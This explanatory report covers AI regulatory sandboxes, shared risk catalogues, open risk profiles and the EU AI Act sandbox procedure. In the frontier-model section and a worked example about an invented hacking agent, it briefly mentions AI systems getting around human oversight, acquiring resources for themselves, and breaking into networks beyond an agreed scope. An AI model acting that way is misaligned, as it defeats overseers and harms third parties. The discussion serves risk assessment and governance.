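# Regulatory sandboxes, open risk profiles and intervention scenarios for testing AI before deployment

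## What sandboxes, risk profiles and intervention scenarios are

Testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system before deployment means looking for potential harms while few or no people depend on it. Governments use three tools for this. In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority supervises the testing of a new product for a limited time under agreed conditions, sometimes with rules relaxed. A risk profile is a structured statement of the risks of one system or class of systems, with the evidence and safeguards for each risk. An intervention scenario describes a possible course of events in advance: the trigger (the observation or test result that prompts a response), the authority that responds, and the action it will take.

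A risk profile is usually based on a risk catalogue, a published and structured list of the ways AI in general can cause harm. Some profiles are open, or "open-source", meaning that anyone may reuse them, though the model a profile covers may well be a trade secret.

The tools are used in sequence. Suppose a company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. The catalogue lists unfair discrimination among the known harms of AI, so examiners know to look for it. The profile applies that entry to this product, recording that the software may rank women lower because it learned from ten years of decisions by an employer who mostly hired men, and that the proposed safeguard is a recruiter who reviews each ranking. In the test environment, examiners submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and measure the gap in rank. The intervention scenario specifies what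 happens if the gap is large, for example that the authority halts the trial until the company has retrained the software and it passes a repeat of the test.

If the sandbox, the risk profile or the intervention scenario is missing, the other two lose much of their use. Without a profile, examiners can end up measuring whatever is easy to measure. If nobody tests the profile, it only lists concerns. And if nobody has agreed on a scenario, a bad result only starts an argument about what to do, just when the company most wants to launch.

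Testing can also add information to a risk profile. Singapore ran a pilot in which 16 specialised testers examined AI applications from 17 organisations in nine countries. *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies that compares and advises on public policy, reports that one chatbot handled English queries safely but leaked confidential information when prompted in Mandarin. Data leakage is a familiar harm, but the test added a detail to this chatbot's profile, which is that a safeguard that worked in one language failed in another.

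### Two meanings of "sandbox"

Lawyers and engineers mean different things by "sandbox". Ruschemeier (2025), in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*, traces the term to computer science. There, a sandbox is a test environment isolated from other systems so that whatever a program does inside it cannot spread. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement between a company and an authority, and it does not have to isolate the system being tested.

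Regulatory supervision and an isolated test environment can each exist without the other. In the first financial sandbox, in Britain, one firm tested transfers from pounds to South African rand through a digital currency. The regulator supervised the test, but the transfers took place in the live market and were not isolated from the rest of the financial system. Conversely, a programmer who runs untested code on a machine with no network connection has an isolated environment and needs no regulator's permission.

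In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) distinguish regulatory sandboxes from technical ones, and complain that a growing number of European projects call themselves "AI sandboxes" without making clear which they are. In a regulatory sandbox, a company works with the competent authority, the public body legally responsible for supervision. A technical sandbox offers tools for experiment and evaluation outside the formal legal framework. Under their scheme, a company may use a regulatory sandbox for legal guidance alone and bring test results from elsewhere. It may also ask for technical testing there, in which case the authority needs outside experts or its own engineers. Such hybrids already exist, and the OECD cites Britain's "supercharged sandbox", which combines oversight with computing infrastructure.

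The distinction matters for safety because legal supervision and isolation protect against different failures. Legal supervision gives an authority the power to stop a test, but it does not keep a program from reaching the internet. Isolation can prevent that, if it works, but it does not settle who sees the results or who has to act on them. A government that announces an "AI sandbox" could be offering either one, for example free legal advice or servers disconnected from the internet.

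### From clinical trials to finance, and from finance to AI

The regulatory sandbox goes back to *FinTech Futures*, a March 2015 review of financial technology ("fintech") by Mark Walport, then the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Walport modelled the idea on clinical trials, in which doctors test new treatments on patients under the supervision of a medicines regulator. Walport thought firms could pilot financial products on real customers in the same way, with ethical approval, an agreed protocol, a provisional licence and close oversight. The finance minister adopted the recommendation in that month's Budget and gave the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in Britain, the job of carrying it out, according to the government's *Science advice driving innovation* (2025).

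The FCA published its design in November. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) describes a "safe space" where businesses can test new products without at once facing all the usual regulatory consequences. It offered several ways of doing so:

- A start-up without a licence could get a restricted authorisation, enough to run its test and no more.
- A licensed firm could ask for guidance on how a rule applied to its test, or for a waiver where the FCA had the power to grant one.
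- The FCA could also write a letter promising not to take enforcement action over the test. It would keep the right to close the trial, and the firm would remain liable to its customers.

The medical model is clearest in one option for protecting customers, which would let firms test only on people who had given informed consent. The FCA was already using "sandbox" for a second arrangement in the same document. It proposed a "virtual sandbox", built by industry, where firms could try products on public or shared data without entering the real market.

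The FCA opened applications to its sandbox in June 2016. Over the first two rounds 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 had tested or were testing when it published its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). Every firm had to write an exit plan for closing its test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. The exit plan is a small-scale intervention scenario, except that the firm could trigger it as well as the regulator. Only one firm used its plan in the first year, and it did so because too few customers had taken up the product.

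The analogy with medicine is loose. A drug trial tests whether a treatment is safe and whether it works, while many firms used the FCA's sandbox to find out whether anyone would buy their product. The FCA did impose safeguards, such as extra capital or a human adviser who checked automated advice, but its stated aim was competition in the interests of consumers, and it counted investment and market launches among its signs of success. Authorities that adopt the sandbox to detect dangerous AI are using it for a rather different purpose.

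Other regulators copied the idea quickly. ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, lists Britain, Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia and Abu Dhabi among the places where sandboxes emerged in 2016. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) counted 73 of them in 57 jurisdictions by November 2020. More than half dated from 2018 and 2019, and 70 percent were in emerging and developing economies, according to the World Bank's *Key Data from Regulatory Sandboxes across the Globe* (2020). In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) found financial sandboxes in 19 of the 27 EU member states in 2024, but notes that there is little research on how much good they did.

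Regulatory sandboxes take so many forms that no definition is universally accepted. The most useful short definition comes from the OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a manual for regulators, which describes them as "controlled experiments with selected participants over defined periods of time". Their purpose, according to the OECD, is to understand an innovation's opportunities and risks and to work out rules that suit it. The toolkit also advises regulators to draw up an initial profile of what might go wrong, complete enough to show the "red flags", and to consider countermeasures before the sandbox opens. Ordinary sandbox practice in fields other than AI therefore already combines risk profiles, tests and planned responses.

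The OECD adds that a sandbox typically involves a temporary waiver of some rules, and its earlier report *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* (2023) describes the waiver as something participants obtain. That description is too narrow for AI. Financial sandboxes helped firms deal with old rules that weren't written for their products. As Ahern points out, the European Union instead wrote a new law for AI, the AI Act of 2024, and attached sandboxes to it so that companies could learn what the new rules required of them. Ahern lists the inability to relax legal rules among the reasons companies may stay away from these sandboxes, while Buscemi and colleagues think authorities may grant temporary exemptions under certain conditions. Either way, a scheme can be a regulatory sandbox without suspending any rules, but it must have a supervising authority.

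The AI Act requires every member state to provide a sandbox. Governments elsewhere have set them up voluntarily. By February 2025, the Datasphere Initiative, which tracks such schemes, had identified more than 60 sandboxes worldwide for AI, data and related technology. National practice still varies considerably. On 9 September 2026, the European Commission proposed common principles for regulatory sandboxes of all kinds. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes these principles as non-binding.

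### Products and frontier models

"Dangerous AI" covers two things that call for different tests. The first is the high-risk product. Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its use could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must then meet set requirements before sale. Ahern's examples are software that filters job applicants and software for university admissions. The underlying method may be ordinary. A program that sorts photographs by resemblance is harmless in a holiday album, but a similar program that sorts medical scans could lead to a patient's death. Because the use is known, examiners can ask concrete questions, such as how often the software misses a tumour, for which patients, and whether the doctor notices.

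A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. It has no single use to examine, since one user may ask it to draft a letter and another may ask it to look for weaknesses in a hospital's network. Examiners therefore judge it by what it could do if asked, such as whether it could help a novice make a weapon, and by what it tends to do unasked, such as whether it would get around human oversight. Testing may itself be risky, because a model that can break into networks might do so during the test. Such a model must therefore be isolated before it is tested, a precaution that a hiring tool hardly needs.

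The line between the two is not always clear. If a company builds a medical assistant on a frontier model, the assistant has to pass tests as a product, while the underlying model still raises every question about capabilities. Regulators also have a decade of experience with sandboxes for products, but less with frontier models. Officials from seven countries compared their AI sandboxes at an OECD event in November 2025, and one question left open was how public institutions could build the expertise to supervise frontier-level systems.

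### The Collingridge dilemma

All of these tools respond to a timing problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". For example, countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and by then industries, jobs and whole suburbs depended on driving.

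For AI, a regulator who acts early has to write rules for products that barely exist. A regulator who waits will know more, but by then hospitals and employers may have reorganised their work around the software. Ahern sees the AI Act as an answer to the dilemma, since it regulates before the technology has settled in, but this leaves uncertainty about what the Act's broad principles mean for a given system.

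A sandbox is an attempt to learn about a technology while it is still easy to change. Genus and Stirling take from Collingridge the point that knowledge about a class of similar decisions can help avoid big mistakes, even without operating experience of the particular technology. A risk catalogue stores that kind of knowledge. An intervention scenario helps with control, because the authority settles its response before anyone has a business to lose. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable and options open. Collingridge also preferred many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure, a warning that applies closely to frontier models, with their enormous data centres.

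*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that forty years of experience refute the bleakest version of the dilemma. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory, for example, still emits known pollutants that regulators know how to limit. The article judges that even nuclear power and civil aviation, whose risk of rare, severe accidents is hard to calculate, have become fairly safe because they have layers of redundancy and are run by a modest number of competent organisations. The hard cases involve newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend on how people react to an innovation, and capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined.

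On that scale the hiring tool is the easier problem, because discrimination is a familiar harm and there are ways to measure it. A general-purpose model comes close to the article's description of the worst case. As with nuclear power, though, few organisations can build a frontier model, so an authority knows which ones to approach, at least until a developer publishes its model for anyone to download.

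Small tests also cannot detect effects that appear only once a technology has spread. A trial with a few hundred applicants can detect that a hiring program ranks women lower than equally qualified men, but not what happens when most employers in a country use the same program and a person it rejects once is rejected everywhere. To address such harm, the authority has to keep monitoring the product after launch and have its trigger and response in place before the product is widely used.

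## How shared risk catalogues and open risk profiles are built

Companies, universities, standards bodies and governments have published dozens of lists of the harms AI can cause, so examiners who test an AI system seldom have to write their own from nothing. But the lists use the same words for different things. "Privacy risk" can mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or that a government uses AI to watch its citizens, so two companies can both report that they tested for privacy risks when they tested for different ones. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, compare this inconsistency to a known problem in psychology, where researchers give one name to different things or several names to the same thing.

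### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a catalogue of AI risks drawn from other catalogues. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain it. They searched for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks, copied out the risks in each, and sorted them.

The search began in April 2024 with Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven servers that host papers before peer review. Together with citations and experts' suggestions, it produced 17,288 records. That was too many for a small team to read, so two reviewers used software that learns from each decision to keep or reject a paper and moves the most promising ones to the front of the queue. They stopped once several conditions held, among them a run of 50 irrelevant papers. This method nearly missed one of four papers that the team already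 knew to be essential. The software had put it several thousand places down the queue, and the reviewers reached it only by switching to a different model. The team assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. It has since added 31 more suggested by experts and the public.

Slattery and colleagues left out of the catalogue documents that were not in English or that covered only one place, one industry or one kind of risk. A list of the ways software misreads X-rays would not qualify, though an examiner of medical software would want one. The team suggests that people with such narrow interests use specialised taxonomies.

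Five researchers then copied each risk into a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording and page number. They ended up with 1,725 entries. This total counts each document's categories and subcategories separately, so a harm that thirty documents mention can appear thirty times. It is therefore a better measure of how much people have written about AI risk than of how many different risks there are.

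Some documents classify risks by cause and others by effect, so the team built two taxonomies. For each, they started with an existing scheme, tried it on a sample of entries, changed it where entries did not fit, and tried again. The Causal Taxonomy is based on a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. For every risk, a coder decides whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The coder can also answer "other" to each question if the risk is mixed or vague. As described in the source documents, AI systems cause the risk in 42 percent of the coded entries and humans in 38 percent. The risk arises after deployment in 62 percent of entries and before it in 13 percent.

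The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of harm, into seven domains with 24 subdomains between them:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction, which includes relying too much on AI
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

It started from a taxonomy of language-model risks that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022. Attacks on AI systems, races between developers, and systems that fail or pursue their own goals did not fit well in that taxonomy, so the team added categories for them. The added categories cover much of what worries people about frontier models.

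Used together, the taxonomies filter risks by type and cause. The hiring program that ranks women lower counts as unfair discrimination that an AI system causes unintentionally after deployment. A swindler's use of a chatbot to write scam emails counts as fraud that a human causes intentionally. A regulator can set a technical standard for biased software, but both the police and the developer have to deal with fraudsters.

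The repository's entries don't include likelihood or severity, so an examiner can use them to identify risks but not to prioritize them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the repository, has since published a separate survey in which 272 experts ranked AI risks by severity. These rankings are informed opinion, but for most of these harms no better evidence exists yet.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), Version 1 of the catalogue appeared in August 2024 with about 770 categories from 43 documents, and Version 4, of 4 December 2025, added nine documents and about 200 categories. One of the added documents analyses 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI, and another analyses 135 incidents with chatbots. Anyone can propose a document through a public form. The team reviews proposals twice a year and accepted 9 of 78 between March and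 December 2025. In October 2026, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) still gave the totals as 1,725 risks from 74 sources, which suggests that Version 4 is the current one.

Other projects now use the same categories. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI, offers them as a way to classify its cases. The MIT team and CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, have used several taxonomies, including one of risks, to map more than 1,000 laws and policy documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). So a regulator can look up one subdomain and find the predicted risks, the reported incidents and the rules that apply. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a tool that shows all three side by side.

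### From catalogue to profile

To make a profile, the writer goes through a catalogue with one system in mind, sets aside the risks that cannot arise, and rewrites the rest as events that could happen to particular people. The writer then adds the evidence for each risk and the safeguards against it. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that organisations also document the risks they judge irrelevant. A reviewer can then see that the writer considered these risks and can dispute the judgement.

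Sherman and Eisenberg (2023) proposed an early standard template in *AI Risk Profiles*. Both worked at Credo AI, a company that sells tools for AI governance. Each profile contains a summary, a description of the system, a section on nine categories of risk (including abuse and security), evaluation results, and the laws and standards the system meets. For each category, the writer looks for "risk scenarios", which are bad outcomes from any use of the system, including uses the developer never intended. A summary table shows whether each risk is present and whether the developer has a safeguard. Sherman and Eisenberg tried the template on five products, including Anthropic's Claude and the image generator Midjourney, using only public information.

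Sherman and Eisenberg acknowledged that a yes-or-no table gives every risk the same weight. The remote possibility that a chatbot starts acquiring resources for itself counts as much as the likelihood that it brings racial stereotypes into hiring decisions. Numerical scores would separate the two, but Sherman and Eisenberg argued that without data on actual harm, scores mostly reflect the bias of whoever assigns them, so they kept the table as the more conservative choice. They also thought that trials in regulatory sandboxes could supply evidence about a system's effects on society, which standard tests predict badly.

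The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published on 8 September for public bodies that build, buy or run AI, scores risks numerically. It also has nine categories, though they include financial loss and people's ability to contest a decision. A team rates each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two. A rare catastrophe (1 × 5) therefore gets the same score as a near-certain but negligible problem (5 × 1). The lowest likelihood band covers everything under 5 percent, so a chance of one in 25 and a chance of one in a million get the same rating. Teams may add weights, and the method is probably good enough for a department choosing an office assistant. It would be a poor guide to a frontier model, where much of the concern is about rare and very severe outcomes.

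The toolkit's most useful idea for a national authority is the central log. The Government Digital Service encourages each department to keep one log of its AI risks and to share it with the Service and with a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That team prepares common scenarios and traces their causes, and the logs help it choose the risks where this work would help most. If five departments report that the same transcription tool invents sentences, the Service or the team can deal with the problem once for all of them. However, sharing is voluntary, and the logs circulate within government, whereas anyone may reuse an open risk profile.

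In the United States, "profile" has a broader meaning. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and is now revising it. NIST's profiles apply such frameworks to a technology or a sector, whereas Sherman and Eisenberg's each cover a single product. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 describes risks particular to generative AI and proposes actions for managing them. In April 2026 NIST announced another profile for critical infrastructure such as power and water. According to NIST's *Concept Note*, the aim is to increase confidence in deploying AI agents. NIST also wants operators to be able to tell developers what they require. A water company could start from such a profile and fill in the details of the system it plans to buy.

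NIST has also drafted a profile for cybersecurity and held working sessions on its content in 2026. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* highlights an item that asks organisations to define in advance the conditions for disabling an AI system's autonomy, which is part of what an intervention scenario needs.

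### Translating between catalogues

A company that has sorted its risks under one catalogue will not want to redo the work for a regulator that prefers another. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that IBM researchers built to address this problem by linking the entries of nine catalogues, including those of MIT and NIST. IBM's own catalogue, the AI Risk Atlas, gives each risk a description, a reason for concern, a public example where one exists, and the related risks in other catalogues.

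Vejsbjerg and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and offers advice. The user describes the chatbot and chooses a catalogue, and a language model proposes which risks apply. The user reviews the list and can open any entry to see its definition, its counterparts in other catalogues, the available safeguards and the tests that measure it. They can then download the result as a file that other programs can read. The researchers report more than 5,700 visits to the demonstration and positive informal feedback. This shows interest but is little evidence of how often the language model overlooks a risk, so whoever signs the profile still has to read the system's documents.

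Links between catalogues also need care, because linked risks can differ. The Atlas entry for hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things fluently, links to NIST's "confabulation" and to "overreliance", from a list by the software security organisation OWASP. Confabulation is nearly a synonym, but overreliance describes what people do with a false answer. A company that ticked off overreliance after measuring only hallucination would not know how often nurses using its chatbot believe its false answers.

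*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out that IBM's Atlas groups risks by where they originate, such as in a model's input or output, while regulators group them by the harm they do, so matching the Atlas to a law takes extra work. The paper still rates the Atlas as one of the most practical published frameworks, and notes that specialist audit firms mostly keep theirs secret. Its criticism may be biased because it proposes a competing taxonomy, though IBM's software now includes that one too.

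### Government assessments of named models

A hospital cannot learn from a general catalogue how dangerous a particular model is. In March 2023 Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, set up a free database of risks in publicly available models. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit research organisation, helped turn it into an open-source project that August. Governments have since begun to publish their own tests of individual models.

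On 23 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a joint study of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2 percent for Kimi K3, against an average of 76.2 percent for unnamed top US models.

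The timing of the assessment was as important as the score. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Moonshot had launched the model on 17 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make a model work, by 27 July. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run and modify it, and the copies can't be recalled. The assessment came out four days before that date, early enough to warn defenders about the capabilities attackers might soon have on their own machines.

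An assessment of cyber capabilities covers only one part of a risk profile. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The committee's report also calls for an American alternative to those models, so it is not a neutral source, but the technical point applies to any country's models. For example, a model that is mediocre at hacking could still write insecure code for its users, and no test of hacking would reveal this.

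### What makes a profile open

Being free to read is not enough. A profile is open when other people can copy it, build on it and get its mistakes put right, which takes four things:

- A licence that permits reuse. The MIT data carry a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone copy and adapt them with credit. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus*, as the company now calls its software, uses Apache 2.0, a licence with similar freedoms for code.
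- A format that a machine can read. With a spreadsheet or a structured data file, an authority can compare the same line across fifty profiles. With fifty PDF files it needs fifty readers.
- Versions with numbers and dates, so that a regulator and a company can tell whether they are arguing about the same text.
- A route for corrections. MIT takes suggestions through its form, and IBM invites outsiders to contribute catalogues and links through the software's public code repository.

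An open licence does not guarantee that a risk profile is good, and it helps a careless one spread faster. The main protection against this is the route for submitting corrections, provided somebody reads them.

### One entry, worked through

Suppose a company sells Magpie, an invented AI agent that looks for security holes in its customers' networks. Magpie has to be good at hacking to be worth buying. One entry in its profile might look like this, with all the figures made up:

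| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | If a computer has a known flaw that its owner has not repaired, Magpie can write a working attack and carry it out without human help. |
| Route to harm | A criminal opens an account, passes off someone else's network as their own and has Magpie break in. |
| Who is exposed | Organisations that are slow to install security updates, such as small clinics and town councils, and the people whose records they hold. |
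| Evidence | In an isolated test environment, Magpie took over 12 of 40 practice computers: 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 18 to 45 percent. |
| Safeguard | Customers must prove that they own a network before Magpie starts work. Testers posing as criminals got past this check in 2 of 20 attempts. |
| Remaining risk | About 3 percent for each attempt on a computer with such a flaw, with a wide margin of error. Higher for a criminal who learns how to pass the check. |
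| Date | Tested on version 2.1, 2 November 2026. Lapses after six months, or as soon as the company changes the model, its tools or the ownership check. |

The hazard line is deliberately narrow. A broader line such as "Magpie could assist cyberattacks" would be true but useless, because no test could establish the extent to which it is true. The route to harm includes people who never bought the product and cannot refuse it, whom customer surveys would miss.

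Multiplying the 10 percent chance of getting past the ownership check by the 30 percent chance of taking over the computer gives a remaining risk of 3 percent per attempt. After 23 independent attempts, the criminal has an even chance of at least one success. The attempts would probably not be independent, though, because someone who has found a forged document that fools the check will use it again, and each later attempt would then have a 30 percent chance of success. The tests are also so small that, with 2 successes in 20 attempts, the true rate of getting past the check could lie anywhere between 3 and 30 percent. The entry should give the counts as well as the percentages so that readers can see how uncertain the rates are.

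Magpie's risk profile needs another entry, for break-ins that nobody intends. Magpie might follow a connection out of the customer's network and break into a supplier's. Checking who owns the customer's network would not prevent this, so the company would need a filter that blocks every address outside an agreed list. If testers run Magpie 60 times without the filter and it never breaks into an outside network, the true rate could still be as high as 5 percent, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of clean runs. At 1,000 jobs a month, that would mean up to 50 break-ins a month. An authority can turn entries like these into triggers by setting in advance the rate at which it must act.

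### Gaps, disagreements and stale entries

The documents behind the MIT repository cover on average only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most comprehensive covers 20. Examiners who rely on one published list will therefore usually miss most of the subdomains. Combining the lists helps, but the result will still lack any risk that everyone has overlooked. Only 7 percent of the documents mention the risks that arise when AI agents interact, even though an agent like Magpie may well encounter another company's defensive agent in its first week of use.

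One reply is that a catalogue sets a minimum that teams can add to. The UK toolkit tells teams to identify as many scenarios as they can, however unlikely, and to include lawyers and end users as well as engineers. IBM's software lets organisations add their own risks. Reports of real incidents can also add harms that no theorist predicted, but only after somebody has been hurt.

Even when a risk is in the catalogue, two people may classify it differently. Magpie's ability to break into computers could go under "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", in the domain of misuse, or under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", in the domain of system safety. For each entry, one MIT coder chose the single most relevant category and took doubtful cases to the team. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would classify the risks the same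 way. In a trial, their two reviewers agreed on whether to include 21 of 23 papers, but the trial did not cover how risks were classified.

Such a test would have to account for chance agreement. If two coders assigned causes at random, in the proportions found in the repository (42 percent AI, 38 percent human, the rest "other"), they would still agree about 36 percent of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Coders who agreed on 70 percent of risks would score (0.70 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.53. Disagreement does little harm to an examiner who searches several categories, but it matters more for statistics about which risks the literature neglects, because those depend directly on how the coders classified each risk.

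Catalogues and profiles also go out of date, and pages on the same website can disagree. The MIT team's announcement of Version 4 still gave the old totals of 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks in its standard description further down. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page repeated those numbers in November 2026, and the home page had paired the new count of risks with the old count of frameworks. In its guide for AI assistants, the initiative tells them to check the current pages before quoting a figure. A wrong total harms nobody, but if Magpie's profile were neglected in the same way, customers would be trusting a test of a model that the company had replaced.

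Names also change. NIST's cybersecurity draft, once the Cyber AI Profile, now appears on the agency's website as the *Cyber SI Profile*. An executive order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. A permanent identifier for each entry would stay the same when names change. An expiry date like Magpie's makes the company responsible for renewal. The UK toolkit likewise tells teams to expect no "final version" of an AI system, and it lists updates to the underlying model as a reason to reassess the risks.

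### Who writes the profile

The developer knows the system best but also has the most to lose from an unflattering risk profile. Sherman and Eisenberg wrote theirs as outsiders partly because a developer may leave out whatever damages its reputation and can hardly be impartial about its own transparency. But outsiders may never hear of an internal test that went badly, and they cannot describe a safeguard that the company keeps confidential.

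It is sensible for the developer to draft the profile and for someone else to supply the evidence. For Magpie, the company would describe the hazard and the ownership check, while examiners from the competent authority, or a laboratory that the company does not choose, would run the tests and sign those lines. For Kimi K3, two governments measured the cyber capabilities themselves. Such testing costs public money and needs rare skills, so few authorities could do it for every product. They could still spot-check, and developers who know that an outsider may repeat any test have a good reason to report results correctly. Profiles should at least identify who wrote each line, since this costs nothing.

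### Publishing dangerous detail

Risk information becomes more dangerous to publish as it gets more specific. A criminal learns nothing from the catalogue entry "Using AI to write malware", but Magpie's profile would become a manual if it named the flaws that Magpie exploits best, reproduced the attack programs, or explained how the testers fooled the ownership check. Even a score alone can help criminals, since they can use a public ranking of models by hacking skill to choose one.

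The usual answer is to publish in tiers. Everyone would see the hazard, the people exposed, the overall result, the safeguard and the date. Other authorities and the makers of the flawed software would also see the specific flaws and how the tests worked. Only the testers would have the attack programs. Governments already do something similar. The House committee's report on Chinese models has a classified annex, and the public comparison for Kimi K3 gave an average for the leading US models without identifying them.

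Secrecy can let a company hide an embarrassing result by citing security, and it prevents researchers from checking the evidence. The public entry should therefore identify the type of information withheld and the outside body that has read it. Someone other than the developer also needs to decide who can access the restricted tier, or critics will be denied access.

Software companies and security researchers have long handled a similar conflict by delaying publication: the researcher reports a flaw to the maker privately and publishes it after the repair. This would work for Magpie, which runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can fix the ownership check for every customer at once. It works less well for a model that people have already downloaded, since no repair reaches all the copies. Delay then only gives possible victims time to protect themselves, which they can do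 only if someone tells them which flaws to fix.

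## How the EU's AI regulatory sandbox works, from application to exit report

Under Articles 57 to 61 of the European Union's AI Act, a provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market, can choose to apply to a competent authority for a limited period in a regulatory sandbox before sale. The authority advises on the rules, supervises development and testing, and writes an exit report on what happened and what it found. Ahern points out that these articles belong to a chapter headed "Measures in Support of Innovation", so finding dangerous systems is not their main purpose. Sandboxes still let an authority see the evidence behind a company's risk profile while the company can change the product cheaply.

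The Act originally required every member state to have at least one national sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that deadline and extended it to 2 August 2027. The Act left the practical details to an implementing regulation, which contains binding rules that the European Commission adopts under the Act. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 and adopted the final text, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), an entry on a Norwegian site that follows EU law, lists 11 November as the publication date and reproduces the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain the rules.

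### Application and selection

The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) lets any public or private provider apply, alone or with a customer. The system must not be on the market yet, unless the provider is about to modify it substantially. A provider with no office or branch in the EU must pay a fee and have a representative there who can answer for it.

The company that sells software for ranking job applicants could therefore apply jointly with an employer. The authority would weigh at least five criteria: whether the company has a legal or practical problem that calls for a sandbox, how much regulators and the industry could learn from the project, whether the project serves the public interest, how mature and economically viable it is, and how innovative the system is. The recitals of the final regulation discuss much the same criteria. They add that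 a new safeguard can count as innovation, and that an authority may consider how many projects it has the resources to accept.

The criteria do not include how dangerous the system might be. A familiar type of hiring program that could do a good deal of harm might lose its place to a harmless but novel system, and a company that expects bad results can choose not to apply. An authority that wants to find the worst products on its market therefore needs inspections as well. Ahern also worries that the innovation criterion requires regulators to judge what is innovative, which they have little practice in doing, and that their choices invite the complaint that they are picking winners.

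The Act gives the authority three months to decide on an application. Applicants can appeal, and according to Europalov's text of the recitals, the procedure should include a right to be heard, access to the file and reasons for the decision. Small and medium-sized companies have priority and pay nothing unless the project causes exceptional costs, which the authority should warn them about in advance. Public bodies pay the same prices, and the authority may charge everyone else the actual cost of the service.

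### The sandbox plan and supervised testing

After selection, the provider and the authority agree on a sandbox plan. In the European Commission's draft, the plan includes a timeline with an end date, the project's aims, the legal requirements it will cover and whether it involves personal data. It also includes, "when considered necessary", safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents. A project's length depends on its complexity and the authority's resources.

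An intervention scenario would naturally go in the plan. For example, the hiring company and the authority could agree in advance to stop testing if women rank an average of five places lower than equally qualified men, although the Act does not require them to set a numerical threshold.

Once work begins, the authority gives guidance, helps the provider identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and checks whether the safeguards work. Ahern expects the everyday work of a sandbox to be preparing what every high-risk system needs before sale: a risk management system, a quality management system, and technical documentation that lets an outsider judge whether the product complies. For the hiring tool, that means showing where the training data came from, how the company checked them for bias, and how a recruiter can overrule the ranking.

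The final recitals encourage but do not require authorities to offer testing infrastructure or refer participants to existing facilities, such as the sector-specific test centres that the EU helps to fund. A member state can apparently meet its duty to provide a sandbox with legal supervision alone and leave the technical tests to the company or a contractor.

Other regulators take part when a project falls within their field. If the system processes personal data, for example, the data protection authority helps supervise that processing. The final recitals also allow notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify certain products before sale, to take part as long as this does not compromise their later work, since a body that helped shape a product's tests could find it harder to judge the results impartially.

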